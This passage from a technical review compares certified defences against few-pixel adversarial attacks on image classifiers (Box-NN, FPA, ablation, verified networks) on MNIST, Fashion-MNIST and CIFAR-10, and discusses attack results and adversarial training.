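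On Fashion-MNIST, Pal and colleagues report a median of 22 pixels for Box-NN and 16 for the original ablation method. They do not compare Box-NN with Jia and colleagues' bounds, which raised the median on MNIST from 8 to 10, or with FPA, which raised it to 12. If FPA with run-off improved on ablation by the same factor on Fashion-MNIST, its median would be 24, ahead of Box-NN. This is speculation, since the factor could easily differ between datasets, but it shows that Box-NN's six-pixel lead over ablation is little evidence that it beats the best voting methods.

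Both medians are higher on Fashion-MNIST, even though it is the harder dataset for ordinary classification. Under the ablation formula, certifying 16 pixels with 20 pixels per view requires the correct label to get 84% of the votes. On MNIST, the correct label's median share at that setting is below 60%. Classifiers must therefore identify many clothing images from scattered pixels more reliably than they identify digits.

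A likely reason is that clothes fill more of the image. A few dozen scattered pixels can show whether an object is long and narrow, like trousers, or low and wide, like a shoe. A digit is a thin stroke, so most of the pixels in a sparse view of it are black. But a sparse view of clothes may not distinguish a shirt from a coat, which would lower accuracy on unaltered images without lowering the median radius. A classifier that is wrong on 30% of images can still have a large median radius if it is very consistent on most of the others.

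Ordinary networks show the opposite pattern. Deng and colleagues ran the σ-zero attack on nine MNIST and two Fashion-MNIST networks, with 100 images each. In total, 71% of the MNIST cases and 52% of the Fashion-MNIST cases survived five changed pixels, with misclassified images counted as failures. The higher certified medians on Fashion-MNIST therefore depend on the classifiers and are not a general property of the images.

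### Why MNIST suits these methods

Most MNIST images have a pure black background, so Box-NN can use narrow intervals for the background pixels and an image can still be very close to a box of its own class. Each pixel where the digit's stroke crosses the background of another class's box adds one to the distance from that box. To certify 13 pixels, the nearest box of another class must be about 26 pixels farther from the image than the nearest box of the correct class. In a photograph, texture and lighting change the values almost everywhere, which also increases the distance to boxes of the correct class.

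The simple background helps voting as well. One white pixel shows that a stroke passes through that point, and a dozen of them narrow down the digit, whereas one coloured pixel in a photograph may belong to almost anything. According to Levine and Feizi, CIFAR-10 is also harder because its images are visually complex but low in resolution, so each pixel carries a lot of information about the label. They cite an attack by Carlini and Wagner that needed to change an average of 8.5 pixels on MNIST and 5.9 on CIFAR-10.

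Hammoudeh and Lowd's results show how much more accuracy a given median costs on CIFAR-10:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| One network that sees the full image | 99.6% | 95.4% |
| FPA with run-off, median 10 | 96.1% | 75.0% |
| Ablation with Jia and colleagues' bounds, median 10 | 93.1% | 64.7% |
| FPA with run-off, best median | 87.2% (12 pixels) | 62.4% (13 pixels) |

FPA's best median on CIFAR-10, 13 pixels, is slightly higher than its best on MNIST, but accuracy falls by 33 points, compared with 12 points on MNIST. At a median of 10 pixels, accuracy still falls by 20 points.

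On CIFAR-10, neither method is consistently more accurate up to a median of 5, but FPA leads from 6 upwards. At a median of at least 6, accuracy is 81.4% for FPA and 80.4% for ablation, counting both versions of ablation. This gap could come from the networks alone, because FPA's network reaches 95.4% on full images and the one in Levine and Feizi's original experiments reached 93.0%. The 10-point gap at a median of 10 is too large to come from the networks alone. FPA with decision trees also leads on two tabular datasets, with medians of 4 features to 1 for predicting temperatures and 3 to 1 for predicting house prices.

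Pal and colleagues report no CIFAR-10 results for Box-NN, so its first place on MNIST is weak evidence of how well it would do on colour images. They expect suitable boxes to be harder to learn for such images.

### Putting verified networks on the same scale

Verifiers test one attack size at a time, so their success rates are not median radii. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, for example, list running times for individual images, allowing five changed pixels for one Fashion-MNIST network, four for another and three for a CIFAR-10 network. Deng and colleagues' success rates also leave out images that an attack had already made the network misclassify, so they look higher than certified accuracy.

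Their detailed results can be converted into bounds on the median radius. If the verifier proves at least 50 of a network's 100 images robust to $r$ changed pixels, the median certified radius on those images is at least $r$. If fewer than 50 images survive the attack at $r$ pixels, the true median is below $r$.

By this measure, the certified median is 5 pixels for seven of the nine MNIST networks, 4 for one and 6 for one. These are lower bounds, because Deng and colleagues gave the verifier at most half an hour per image and tested no more than six pixel changes. For one of the networks, the true median on these images is exactly 5, because the verifier proved 52 images robust to five changed pixels and the attack failed on only 46 when it could change six.

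For the smaller Fashion-MNIST network, the verifier proved 58 of 100 images robust to four changed pixels, and only 49 survived five, so the network's true median is 4. The larger network's is 4 or 5. With so few images, these values could easily be off by a pixel, but the gap to ablation's 16 and Box-NN's 22 is much larger. A better verifier could not close that gap, because the attacks show that the networks themselves are fragile.

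On MNIST, the Pointwise attack sets a similar limit for ordinary networks. It fooled a plain network by changing a median of 9 pixels, so the network's true median robustness is about 8 pixels at most. The original ablation certificate only matches this limit, while Box-NN, FPA with run-off and the improved ablation bounds exceed it. The same attack fooled a nearest-neighbour classifier with a median of 10 pixels. Box-NN's certified median is higher, even if the stricter tie rule lowers it to 12, so replacing stored images with learned boxes seems to give a real gain in robustness.

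However, the ordinary networks are more accurate on unaltered MNIST images, where FPA with a median of 12 misclassifies about one in eight. An ordinary network with a verifier may be a better choice for an application that expects one or two bad pixels.

The verifier results from 2025 and 2026 cover at most six changed pixels, so they are not directly comparable with the medians of Box-NN and FPA.

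### What attacks and adversarial training add

Pal and colleagues report certificates for Box-NN, and Hammoudeh and Lowd for FPA, but neither paper reports attacks, so there is no comparable upper limit for these methods. For the original ablation method, the attack median is 31 pixels, well above the certified median of 8. The methods may therefore rank differently by true robustness than by certified radius. Ablation could have the lowest certified median and still be the hardest to fool in practice, if its proof underestimates robustness the most.

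Adversarial training trains a network on attacked images but gives no certificate, so attacks are also the main way to judge it. Pal and colleagues say it seems ineffective against few-pixel attacks. This agrees with the result for the $\ell_\infty$-trained MNIST network, which was easier to fool than a plain one, but not with the results for the $\ell_2$-trained networks, which resisted few-pixel attacks well.

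Training against few-pixel changes also gives mixed results. For the MNIST network that Deng and colleagues retrained in this way, these are the numbers of images, out of 100, that survived σ-zero:

| Changed pixels | Original network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91 | 89 |
| 4 | 82 | 80 |
| 5 | 68 | 70 |
| 6 | 59 | 60 |

The differences are too small to show any effect on resistance to this attack. But the verifier proved more images robust after retraining, so retraining made robustness easier to prove without making the network measurably harder to attack. This may be expected, because the training used a method for certified defence. Training directly on attacked images could have a different effect.

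Other evidence suggests that adversarial training can help. Kantchelian and colleagues' boosted trees became much harder to fool after training on altered images. The two networks trained to resist sPGD also kept some of their robustness under Sparse-RS, but far less than they had shown in tests with sPGD alone, which means that much of their robustness was specific to the attack used in training. Pal and colleagues' claim is therefore too broad, although networks trained against one few-pixel attack need to be tested with others.
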